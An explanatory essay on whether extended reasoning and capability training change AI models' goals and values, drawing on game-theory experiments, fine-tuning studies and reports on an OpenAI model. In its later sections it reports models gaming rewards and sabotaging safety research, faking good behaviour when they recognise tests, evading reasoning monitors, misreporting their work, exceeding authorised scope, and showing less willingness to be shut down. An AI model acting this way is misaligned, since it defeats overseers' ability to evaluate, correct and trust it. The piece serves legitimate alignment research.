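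These experiments show that reasoning can change a model's choices a great deal, though the direction depends on the model and the task. They provide little evidence that its final goals change. In some of them, the researchers made the model reason more by changing its instructions, and the new instructions could also have affected its choices.

### Fifteen steps towards keeping the money

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, to play a public goods game with three other players. Each player has 100 points and either contributes all of them to a group project or keeps them all. As in the common-pot game from the studies of human thinking time, the contributions are doubled and shared equally. The players decide at the same time and play only once.

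In Li and Shirado's experiments, GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered without step-by-step reasoning. When it had to write five or six reasoning steps before deciding, its cooperation rate fell by about 60 percent, and with 15 steps it contributed in 33 of 100 trials. In a separate test, Li and Shirado showed GPT-4o its first response and asked it to reflect, consider the outcomes and respond again, which reduced cooperation by 57.7 percent.

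The differences are far too large to be chance, but the instructions may explain part of the effect of reflection. If someone asks you to reconsider your answer, you may suspect that it was wrong. The researchers could have tested this by telling GPT-4o that it had first decided to keep its points, then asking it to reflect using the same wording. If it had often switched to contributing, the request would have caused part of the effect.

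### Why keeping the points pays

The project doubles each 100-point contribution and divides it equally among the four players, so each player gets 50 points per contribution. If k of the other three players contribute, a player who contributes gets 50(k + 1) points, and one who keeps her points ends up with 100 + 50k.

| Other players who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from keeping |
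|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 250 |

Keeping the points gives a player 50 more than contributing them, whatever the others do. But if all four players reason this way, each ends up with 100 points instead of the 200 they would have had if all contributed.

Whether it is a mistake to contribute depends on what the player cares about. A contribution costs her 50 points and gives each of the others 50. If she values a point for another player at w times a point for herself, she should contribute when:

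3 × 50 × w > 50, or w > 1/3

A selfish player (w = 0) should keep her points, and one who cares about everyone equally (w = 1) should contribute. Better reasoning would therefore lead these two players to opposite choices. Arithmetic alone can't explain why GPT-4o contributed less. The model must also have given its own points much more weight than the other players' points, at least in the trials where it kept them.

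The prompt described the payoffs to GPT-4o and said that "preferable strategies" were uncertain, but gave it no goal. In one trial with five steps, GPT-4o began by clarifying the objective and ended by considering uncertainty and ensuring self-interest, so it seems to have supplied the goal itself.

Li and Shirado suggest that training on human feedback makes models generous by default, and that reasoning techniques may have inherited a competitive outlook from programs built to win at poker. The second suggestion seems doubtful for GPT-4o, since they only asked it to write out more steps. A simpler explanation may be that step-by-step analyses of such games are common in economics textbooks, which usually assume that players want to maximise their own payoffs. A model that starts to write like a textbook may reproduce that assumption.

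They also see a parallel with people who become greedier when they stop to think, although that human finding mostly failed to replicate.

### The same model or a different one?

Li and Shirado also compared ordinary models with models built to reason. OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials and its o1 in 20. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash contributed in 100 and its reasoning version in 2. The models in each pair were trained differently, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of reasoning. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, the researchers only switched on its extended thinking mode, and contributions fell from 99 to 93.

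The drop was smallest in the only pair where the model stayed the same, which might suggest that training caused most of the difference in the other pairs. But extra reasoning lowered GPT-4o's cooperation by 63 percentage points with its weights fixed, so it can have a large effect on some models.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), another comparison of reasoning and conventional models, has the same problem. In the study, groups of seven AI players played a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each round, a player received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute. The game multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally. Players could also join an institution whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish one another.

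The four conventional models contributed an average of 13.7 to 18.7 tokens per round, and the reasoning models 5.4 to 12.6. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning may impair cooperation. But they also ran one of the reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini, at three reasoning settings. Its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at the low setting to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, whereas we would expect it to fall if better reasoning impaired cooperation.

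This increase is uncertain because contributions at the high setting varied so much. About 66 percent were 15 tokens or more, and about 30 percent were 5 or fewer. If the increase is real, the threat of punishment could explain it. In a group of seven, a player who contributes 20 tokens gets back 20 × 1.6 / 7 ≈ 4.6, so she loses about 15.4. Each punishment token takes 3 tokens from the person who receives it. If she keeps everything and each of the other six players responds with one punishment token, she loses 18. Even a selfish player should then contribute, and a player who reasons further ahead is more likely to notice this.

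More reasoning could therefore make a selfish model less cooperative in one game and more cooperative in another, although its goal is the same in both.

### When cooperation costs nothing

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 5 points if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 2 and the defector gets 7. Each model played 20 rounds against a scripted partner that was either generous or exploitative.

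The three newer models, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2, all reason before they answer. They cooperated 91 percent of the time with generous partners and 18 percent with exploitative ones. Overall, they cooperated about as often as or more often than older models from the same companies that did not reason at length. Claude 4.6 Sonnet cooperated 56.7 percent of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 56.8 percent, while GPT 5.2 cooperated 54.4 percent of the time and GPT-4o 42.9 percent.

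De Melo and colleagues then changed the payoffs to create a harmony game, in which cooperation is best for everyone. A player who cooperates gets 8 points if her partner cooperates and 7 if he defects. A player who defects gets 7 or 3 in the same two cases. Selfish and altruistic players should both cooperate, so anyone who defects has probably either misunderstood the payoffs or just copied her partner.

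The reasoning models cooperated in every round of the harmony game. The older models cooperated only about 60 percent of the time, and their explanations suggest that they often tried to match their partner's moves. Some of their defections in the prisoner's dilemma may therefore have come from poor understanding rather than selfishness.

The newer models could have done better because they reasoned for longer or because they had better training. To examine this, the researchers set the newer models' thinking effort to the minimum and had them play the harmony game again. The models still cooperated every time, except that Claude 4.6 Sonnet defected in the fifth round against a partner who had defected four times in a row, partly to signal that it was changing its strategy. GPT 5.2 sometimes made small mistakes when explaining why it cooperated.

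Training therefore probably explains most of the improvement in the harmony game. De Melo and colleagues did not vary thinking effort in the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff. They say that isolating the effect of thinking would require switching it on and off in a fixed checkpoint, ideally at several levels of effort.

In the last round of the prisoner's dilemma, there is no future cooperation to protect. With a generous partner, Claude 4.6 Sonnet always cooperated in that round, GPT 5.2 always defected, and Gemini 3 did some of each. All three had understood the harmony game perfectly, so they were probably about equally able to read a payoff table. They may have had different goals, or different ideas about how they were supposed to play.

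### Longer reasoning is not always better reasoning

If a model chooses differently after reasoning for longer, the new choice could be a mistake. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, gave models simple questions surrounded by irrelevant information. In one, the model has an apple and an orange and must say how many fruits it has, but the prompt also contains math puzzles. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without extended reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 percent as it reasoned longer.

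In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4 put less weight on study time, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic tests, so such failures aren't typical, but they show that a model can reason for longer without getting better at the task.

Gema and colleagues also used 15 sets of questions about safety. In the set on survival instinct, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that expressed willingness to be turned off fell from 60 to 47 percent as it reasoned for longer. The share rose from 72 to 76 percent for OpenAI's o3 and hardly changed for DeepSeek R1. Most results on the other sets were flat or noisy, and the researchers focused on survival instinct because its trends were clear. With so many sets and several models, Claude Sonnet 4's drop could easily be partly due to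 chance. Even if it is real, it doesn't show that longer reasoning generally makes models express less willingness to be turned off.

Researchers also have to be careful about why some answers involve more reasoning than others. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided models' errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is a consistent tendency towards a particular wrong answer, and variance is inconsistency between attempts at the same question. Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake, and 1 if its mistakes show no consistent tendency.

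Hägele and colleagues compared a model's longer and shorter attempts at the same difficult science questions. The longer attempts were about as accurate but had higher error-incoherence. Yet when the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell. The correlation within one model had the opposite sign from the effect of changing the budget. A likely reason is that a model reasons longer when it is already confused, much as a student who spends an hour on a question often doesn't know how to answer it.

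We can divide GPT-4o's error in the public goods game into bias and variance in the same way, if we treat contributing as the intended choice. Let p be the proportion of trials in which it contributes. With squared errors, bias² is (1 − p)² and variance is p(1 − p), so the share of error due to variance is p. This share was 0.96 without step-by-step reasoning and 0.33 with 15 steps. Without it, GPT-4o consistently contributed, with rare refusals. With 15 steps, most of its error came from a consistent tendency to keep the points, though it still contributed in a third of trials.

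### Models that rewrite their own instructions

A model's reasoning in one conversation normally has no effect on the next. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let models save some of their conclusions by rewriting their own system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. The models could not change their weights.

Six models each started with an empty prompt. Each model drafted a new version of the prompt, tried it out in conversations, and then adopted it, revised it or declared that it had finished. In some runs the model had no assigned goal, in others it had to make itself happier, and in the rest it had to create a better version of itself. There were three runs for each combination of model and instruction, or 54 in total. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each declared that they had finished in all nine of their runs, but GPT-4o did so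 in only one of its nine. One GPT-4o run continued for 101 versions.

For every model, honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared as values in most runs, usually from the first version onwards. No model wrote a prompt that included deception or the pursuit of power as a value. But the wording was less stable, and in 22 of the 54 runs the model at some point dropped all the vocabulary for at least one of four core values: honesty, helpfulness, safety and acknowledging uncertainty.

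A value that disappears from the prompt may still be in the weights. Claude Sonnet 4.5 once reduced its instructions to eight words: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." They don't mention helping users, but a model trained to be helpful may still help them. A model that wanted to preserve its goals would also have had little reason to write them all down, since the experiment could not change its weights.

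The models' assigned goals had a clearer effect on their prompts. In eight of the 18 runs where a model was told to make itself happier, its final prompt did not describe a user. This happened in none of the runs without an assigned goal.

Stroganov measured the values models stated, not how they behaved, and it isn't clear that most of the models improved. In a blind test, models judged answers written under earlier and later versions of their own prompts. Claude Opus 4.5's later prompt won 7 of 10 comparisons. GPT-4o could not reliably tell the answers apart in any of 20, and GPT-5.1's later prompt won 3 of 18 and lost 8. The experiments show that models can rewrite their instructions many times and still describe themselves in much the same way. Researchers could test whether the rewriting changed the models' values by having each one play the public goods game under its first and last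 prompts.

### Three explanations for a changed choice

When a model chooses differently after reasoning for longer, it may be pursuing a different final goal. It may also have found a better way to achieve the same goal, or it may interpret the task differently, for example by treating the game as a test of its economics knowledge.

Better calculation is a good explanation for cooperation in the harmony game, but it doesn't fit every result. Li and Shirado also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet play the dictator game, in which it decides how many of its 100 points to give to a partner who has none. The average gift fell from 41 points to 32 when they switched on extended thinking, even though it takes little calculation to see that giving points away leaves the model with fewer.

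A different understanding of the task seems more plausible there, and would also explain why GPT-4o began one analysis by clarifying the objective. The answers about survival instinct may have a similar explanation. In one question, Claude Sonnet 4 was told that a better AI assistant would replace it and was asked how it felt about being unplugged. Without extended reasoning, it said it had no such feelings and chose the option of being okay with it. After long reasoning, it accepted that the replacement would be the better outcome, but said it noticed a subtle reluctance and chose the other option as the more honest answer. By then it may have taken the question to be about what it could detect in itself rather than which outcome was better.

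None of these studies rules out a change in final goals. Researchers could test for one by having a single model play the public goods game with short and long reasoning, and adding two kinds of information to the prompt. The first would state the payoffs, so that the model knows without any reasoning that contributing loses the model 50 points and gives the others 150 in total. The second would explain that this is not a test of economics, that there is no correct answer, and that the researchers want to know which outcome the model prefers. The table shows how the difference between short and long reasoning should change if only one explanation is true.

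| Explanation | If the prompt works out the payoffs | If the prompt explains the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Better calculation | Difference disappears | Difference remains |
| Different understanding of the task | Difference remains | Difference disappears |
| Different final goal | Difference remains | Difference remains |

If more than one explanation is true, each addition alone might shrink the difference without removing it. The researchers should therefore also test a prompt with both additions. If a difference remained, it would be fairly good evidence of a change in goals.

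They could estimate the size of that change by varying how much the project multiplies contributions. If it multiplies them by m, a player who values others' points at w times her own should contribute when:

m > 4 / (1 + 3w)

Suppose that a model contributes when m exceeds 1.6 with short reasoning, which corresponds to w = 0.5, but only when m exceeds 2.5 with long reasoning, which corresponds to w = 0.2. With long reasoning, it would then be giving other players less than half as much weight. If it contributed even when m was below 1, where every contribution reduces the group's total, it was probably contributing out of habit rather than weighing anyone's points.

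Points are worth nothing to a model, so its choices in a game played for points may not match what it would do when something real is at stake. Any change in its goals would also probably end with the conversation, because the next conversation would start from the same weights.

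## Do an AI model's values change when training makes it more capable?

Unlike longer reasoning, training changes a model's weights, so its effects last. Developers train models mainly to make them better at tasks, but the same training can change how honest a model is, which side it takes in an argument and whether it stays within its instructions.

Experiments clearly show that training can change a model's stances and behavior, and that the result depends heavily on what the data contain and what the training rewards. They are much weaker evidence about whether greater capability itself has an effect, because most of them vary the data about values and keep capability roughly constant.

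### How one update can change both skill and values

A language model has billions of weights, and many of the same weights help to produce its answers about algebra and its answers about lying. When developers train it on a maths problem, they adjust these weights slightly in whatever direction makes a good answer more likely. Suppose a model had only two weights, and its skill and honesty depended on them like this:

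skill = 3w₁ + w₂

honesty = –2w₂

The quickest way to raise skill is to increase w₁ three times as much as w₂. If training adds 0.3 to w₁ and 0.1 to w₂, skill rises by 1 and honesty falls by 0.2, although nobody trained the model to be dishonest. If honesty were w₁ − 3w₂ instead, the same training would leave it unchanged. Developers usually can't tell in advance which of these two cases a real model is closer to.

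The calculation ignores the model's goals, so a tendency to protect them can help preserve them only if the training depends on the model's own answers. For example, a model that detected it was in training might fake the values its developers wanted, leaving the developers nothing to correct.

### Examples, comparisons and rewards

Once a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further in some of these ways:

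- In supervised fine-tuning, they give the model questions with good answers and make those answers more likely.
- In preference optimisation, they give it pairs of answers to the same question and make the preferred answer more likely than the other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this straight from the pairs.
- In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

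These methods overlap. A developer can train a separate model to predict which answers people prefer, then use its predictions as the scores in reinforcement learning. Developers often use proximal policy optimisation (PPO) this way. Any of these methods can teach a model to write better code, and can also change its opinions.

### Where do a model's stances come from?

In *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues tested checkpoints of four small open models throughout post-training. They asked each checkpoint 550 questions about 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and collected five answers to each question. GPT-4o then classified each answer's stance on the topic as supportive, opposed or neutral.

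The researchers fine-tuned copies of the same models on two popular datasets, WildChat, which contains real conversations between people and a chatbot, and Alpaca, which contains synthetic tasks. In a version of Llama 3 with 3 billion weights, training on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, and that probability came close to its peak within the first 9 percent of training. Training on Alpaca barely changed the probability of a neutral answer but raised that of a supportive one by 0.15. The datasets leaned the same way, with 72.3 percent of WildChat's examples on the 11 topics being neutral and 67 percent of Alpaca's being supportive.

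Both collections train a model to follow instructions. If learning that skill had determined the model's opinions, the two copies should have ended up with similar ones. The difference between them must have come from something else in the examples, but it may not be a difference in values. WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides, and a model can copy that habit whatever its values are.

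Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference optimisation, using two common datasets, and concluded that it rarely changes the values set by fine-tuning. That seems fair, since most of the shifts they list are 0.10 or less. But support on climate change rose by 0.20 with PPO and by 0.27 with SimPO, a simpler relative of DPO. They also use the word "minimal", which seems an understatement because the SimPO shift is larger than Alpaca's effect on support for immigration.

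The datasets themselves probably explain why most of the shifts were small. The preferred and rejected answers usually took similar stances and differed mainly in length, tone or style. When the researchers wrote 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it, DPO shifted support for immigration by 0.53 if the supportive answers were the preferred ones. PPO hardly changed it, whichever answers were preferred. PPO tries to maximise:

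reward – β × (distance from the starting model)

Suppose that a new stance would earn the model 1 extra point of reward and move it a distance of 4 from where it started. If β, the penalty per unit of distance, is 0.1, the change is worth 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 points and training will favour it. If β is 0.3, the change is worth 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 points and the model will keep its old stance. So a developer using the same data can preserve or change a model's opinions through the choice of β.

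Fine-tuning changed the models' stances a good deal without lowering their scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The study doesn't show what happens to stances when ability rises.

### When can later training remove a preference?

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the opinions in the training data more tightly. They took survey questions that two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly answered differently. They built 11 training mixtures, in which the share of examples with the first group's answer ranged from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10.

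They trained three models along five paths. One path was supervised fine-tuning alone. In the others, they followed it with DPO, with a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), or with both in either order. They measured a model's leaning like this:

agreement with Democrats = D / (D + R)

Here D is the number of questions on which the model gave the Democrats' most common answer, and R is the same count for Republicans. A score of 0.5 means the model leaned neither way. On questions covered in training, the models usually leaned further than their data did, so a corpus with 70 percent Democratic answers produced a model that agreed with Democrats more than 70 percent of the time.

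To test whether further training could remove a leaning, Liu and colleagues made 11 copies of Llama 3.1 8B with agreement scores from 0.00 to 0.99. A second round of supervised fine-tuning could bring any copy to 0.5, always with a mixture of 40 to 60 percent Democratic answers. DPO preserved more of the original leaning. A balanced mixture left the copies near their starting scores, and the most partisan copies needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach 0.5. On training paths that included GRPO, some copies could not reach 0.5 with any mixture.

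GRPO's resistance to change probably arises because it learns by comparing the scores of several sampled answers to the same question, so it learns nothing when all the answers are the same. If it samples eight answers to a question with two options, a model that chooses one option 60 percent of the time will give eight identical answers in about 2 percent of cases. A model that chooses it 99 percent of the time will do so in about 92 percent of cases (0.99⁸). A strong preference can therefore survive because the model almost never tries the alternative. This can happen without the model wanting anything, though from outside it might look like an agent protecting its goals.

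A model's history also affected how firmly it held its opinions. Liu and colleagues took models that leaned Democratic after three stages of training and fine-tuned them on Republican answers. Models that had leaned Democratic since the first stage switched on 28 percent of the questions where they had given the Democratic answer, compared with 83 percent for models that had first leaned Republican. Two models that give similar answers can therefore respond very differently to further training.

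General task performance did not change systematically with the mixture of opinions, so models with opposite politics were about equally capable. This is good evidence that a model's capability, at least at this modest level, does not determine its opinions. But both studies vary the opinions and keep capability roughly constant, whereas we need an experiment that varies capability and measures whether opinions change.

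### Replacing 5 percent of the training

The most useful controlled comparison comes from OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computation. One received ordinary reinforcement learning data. For the other, they replaced 5 percent of that data with conversations in which the model was rewarded for showing 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The conversations described realistic problems, such as how to update an engineering system when a mistake would be hard to undo.

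| Test | Ordinary training | 5 percent replaced |
|---|---|---|
| New conversations testing the rewarded traits | 0.406 | 0.607 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 0.715 | 0.762 |
| Competition mathematics (HMMT) | 0.662 | 0.710 |
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro) | 0.234 | 0.305 |
| Following instructions | 0.164 | 0.176 |

The model with the replaced data also did better on 44 of 53 other tests of safety and good conduct. Across all 53, its scores were 9.1 percentage points higher on average. Thirty of the improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

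The two models had similar capability but behaved quite differently because 5% of their training rewarded different things. Capability alone therefore did not determine their conduct. No one could have predicted the size of the difference from the models' training computation or science scores alone.

However, the better-behaved model was also somewhat better at science and programming, so greater capability might have caused some of the improvement in conduct. The differences in mathematics and instruction-following could be chance. To test whether the conversations alone caused the improvement, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness. That model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for good traits improved on seven. The reward therefore mattered, but it could still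 have worked partly by raising capability.

That seems unlikely to be the main explanation. In another version, the 5 percent consisted only of conversations about health, yet the model's score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. It's hard to see how a few extra points on a science test could produce such a large change.

Some of the improvement came from refusing more often. On the conduct tests, the model with the replaced data refused 23.9 percent of requests, and the ordinary model refused 13.2 percent. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that the model with the replaced data still did better on 19 of 20 tests when they counted only the questions that neither model refused. This suggests that refusals don't explain all of the improvement, but the training affected which questions were left, so the comparison has the same weakness as dropping hurried players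 who missed a deadline.

The researchers also calculated their error bars from different answers by the same models, not from repeated training runs. Two versions of the ordinary model trained with different random seeds might also have differed, and the fifty-three tests can't show by how much because they all used one pair of models.

### How bad advice about money can affect everything else

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can start to behave badly in unrelated conversations. They called this emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports, for example, that fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data raised its share of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent and lowered its honesty score on the MASK benchmark from 56.3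 to 46.2 percent.

These experiments show that training a model on one subject can change its conduct in many others, so training meant only to add a skill might also change its conduct elsewhere. They don't measure the effect of capability, because learning to give reckless financial advice doesn't make a model more capable.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues came closer to testing this. According to Jagadeesh and colleagues, MacDiarmid's team first taught models facts about reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly. They then used reinforcement learning on tasks where such tricks worked. The models learned to cheat, which raised their scores, and at about the same point in training they began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage AI safety research.

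Whether learning to cheat makes a model behave worse in other ways seems to depend on what the cheating implies about the model. Nevan Wichers and colleagues found that if they told models to misbehave during training, the models were less likely to misbehave later without that instruction. Similarly, an actor who plays a thief because the script requires it doesn't become more likely to steal. If a model can learn the same trick without becoming generally worse, the skill alone can't explain the change in its conduct.

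One explanation is that narrow training replaces the usual assistant with a bad character as the model's default. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests this by blocking, throughout fine-tuning, a part of the model's internal activity that the researchers had linked to such a character. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero across three training runs. Blocking a random part of the same size left it at 27.5 percent. Adding the character-linked activity to the original model made it misbehave without fine-tuning.

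Similarly, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could predict from a model's internal activity before fine-tuning how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Both results suggest that fine-tuning strengthened something already there. If so, it may be more accurate to say that fine-tuning changed which character the model adopts by default than that it gave the model new values. The difference hardly matters to a user who gets dangerous advice, but it matters more to researchers because a character that training has pushed aside might return.

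*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that researchers have found the effect in different families and sizes of model and with different training methods, but still disagree about why it spreads so widely. It also warns that researchers who test only the final model can confuse new misconduct with misconduct that was already there, or with a loss of ability. It recommends comparing each model with its own earlier version, training a matched copy on harmless data, and reporting capability separately.

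Good conduct may also become harder to undo. When Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned their better-behaved model to give bad medical advice, its score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not yet had reinforcement learning. But they did not run this test on the model with ordinary reinforcement learning, so a long period of reinforcement learning might protect a model's existing conduct regardless of what the training rewards.

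### When models recognise the test

A more capable model may behave well in a test because it realises it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, reported that this awareness rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent over a training run focused on capabilities.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 30 percent of situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If training raises the share of tests it recognises from 2 percent to 20.6 percent, its measured misbehaviour rate will fall from 29.4 percent (0.98 × 30) to 23.8 percent (0.794 × 30). The model would seem to have improved by about a fifth, although it would treat real users as before.

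Researchers can reduce this problem by using real requests instead of invented ones. Jagadeesh and colleagues used real requests in 16 of their 53 tests, and the better-behaved model did better on 14 of those 16. Its average advantage across the 16 was 3.6 percentage points, which implies an advantage of about 11.5 points on the other 37. Awareness of being tested could explain part of this gap, but the real requests might also have offered fewer opportunities to misbehave.

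The problem is probably growing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and performed about as well on most alignment tests. thezvi argues that similar scores therefore mean "we are losing ground". This may be right, but it depends on how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test, which a count of signs of awareness doesn't measure. Giving a model the same task with and without the clues that reveal a test would help measure that change.

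Developers could also look for awareness in a model's written reasoning, but this is becoming less reliable. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, and says GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them first.

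Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had become better at complex tasks. It had also become less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, stopping before a task is finished, so the case doesn't show that greater capability by itself made the model less trustworthy. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep a model within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

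Training against laziness could have caused both changes. For example, an assistant might need a password to finish a report. If its training rewarded finished reports and rarely penalised it for exceeding its permissions, it might learn to search a colleague's files for the password instead of asking. It would then complete more reports and break more rules, even if its reasoning had not improved. In that case, making it more capable in some other way might not have led it to break more rules.

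Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI planned to look for the root cause of the deceptive behaviour, keep the same base model for future versions of GPT-6 and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. The plan suggests that OpenAI expected to correct the problem without making the model less capable.

The versions may also have had different alignment training. OpenAI says in *path to astra* that it strengthened this training, and the standards it applies, during a two-week pause after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Any comparison of models from before and after the pause could reflect those changes too.

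OpenAI considered GPT-6.2 Astra more capable than GPT-6 Astra in several areas. It did about as well on most alignment tests, although it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Both successors to GPT-6 Astra gained capability, but only one did badly enough for OpenAI to withhold it. This is weak evidence against a fixed effect of capability on conduct, because OpenAI had strong reason to keep working on the later model until it passed.

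### How to isolate the effect of capability

Researchers could isolate the effect of capability by training copies of one checkpoint differently. A copy that doesn't get the capability training shows almost exactly what the others would have been like without it. The table gives one possible design.

| Group of copies | Problems in the training | Examples about values |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Ones the checkpoint already solves | Same for every group |
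| Mathematics | New and harder mathematics | Same for every group |
| Programming | New and harder programming | Same for every group |
| Science | New and harder science | Same for every group |

The control group needs extra training too, because adding problems reduces the share of training examples that are about values. If 5,000 of a model's 100,000 examples are about values, that share is 5 percent. Adding 300,000 problems reduces it to 1.25 percent. The model might then become less honest because a smaller share of its training was about honesty, but if the control group had no extra training, this would look like an effect of capability.

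Values are hard to keep out of capability training. Liu and colleagues had pairs of models with opposing opinions answer ordinary questions, including school mathematics problems, and trained smaller models on the answers. The data contained no explicit questions about opinions, yet in every comparison the smaller models differed in the same direction as the models they learned from. Researchers who train a model on a stronger model's solutions to hard problems might therefore pass on some of the stronger model's values along with its skill.

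To avoid this, they could let the original checkpoint attempt each problem many times and fine-tune the copies on its correct solutions. They would also have to check that the solutions were real and had not just fooled the marking program. Otherwise they might accidentally repeat the reward-hacking experiment.

Each group should contain several copies, trained with different random seeds. If the honesty scores of identically trained copies have a standard deviation of 3 points, researchers with five copies in each group would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a 6-point difference between two groups. To detect a 3-point difference, they would need nearly 20 copies in each.

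Tests of values should use choices that the original checkpoint already understands, such as dividing money with every payoff stated, so that the more capable copies have no advantage. If researchers instead gave every copy hard dilemmas and discarded the ones it misunderstood, the more capable copies would end up answering a different set of questions. Researchers should also disguise the tests as ordinary work and record how often each copy seems to recognise that it is being tested.

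If the mathematics, programming and science groups all became more capable and their values moved in the same direction, the increase in capability would be the most likely cause. If only the programming group's values changed, something about the programming problems would be a better explanation.

Researchers could then repeat the experiment from checkpoints with opposite values, like the partisan copies of Llama. If moral realists are right that intelligence reveals moral truths, both sets should move towards the same values as they become more capable. They might instead keep their original values or become more extreme in opposite directions, and an average across all the copies could hide that divergence.
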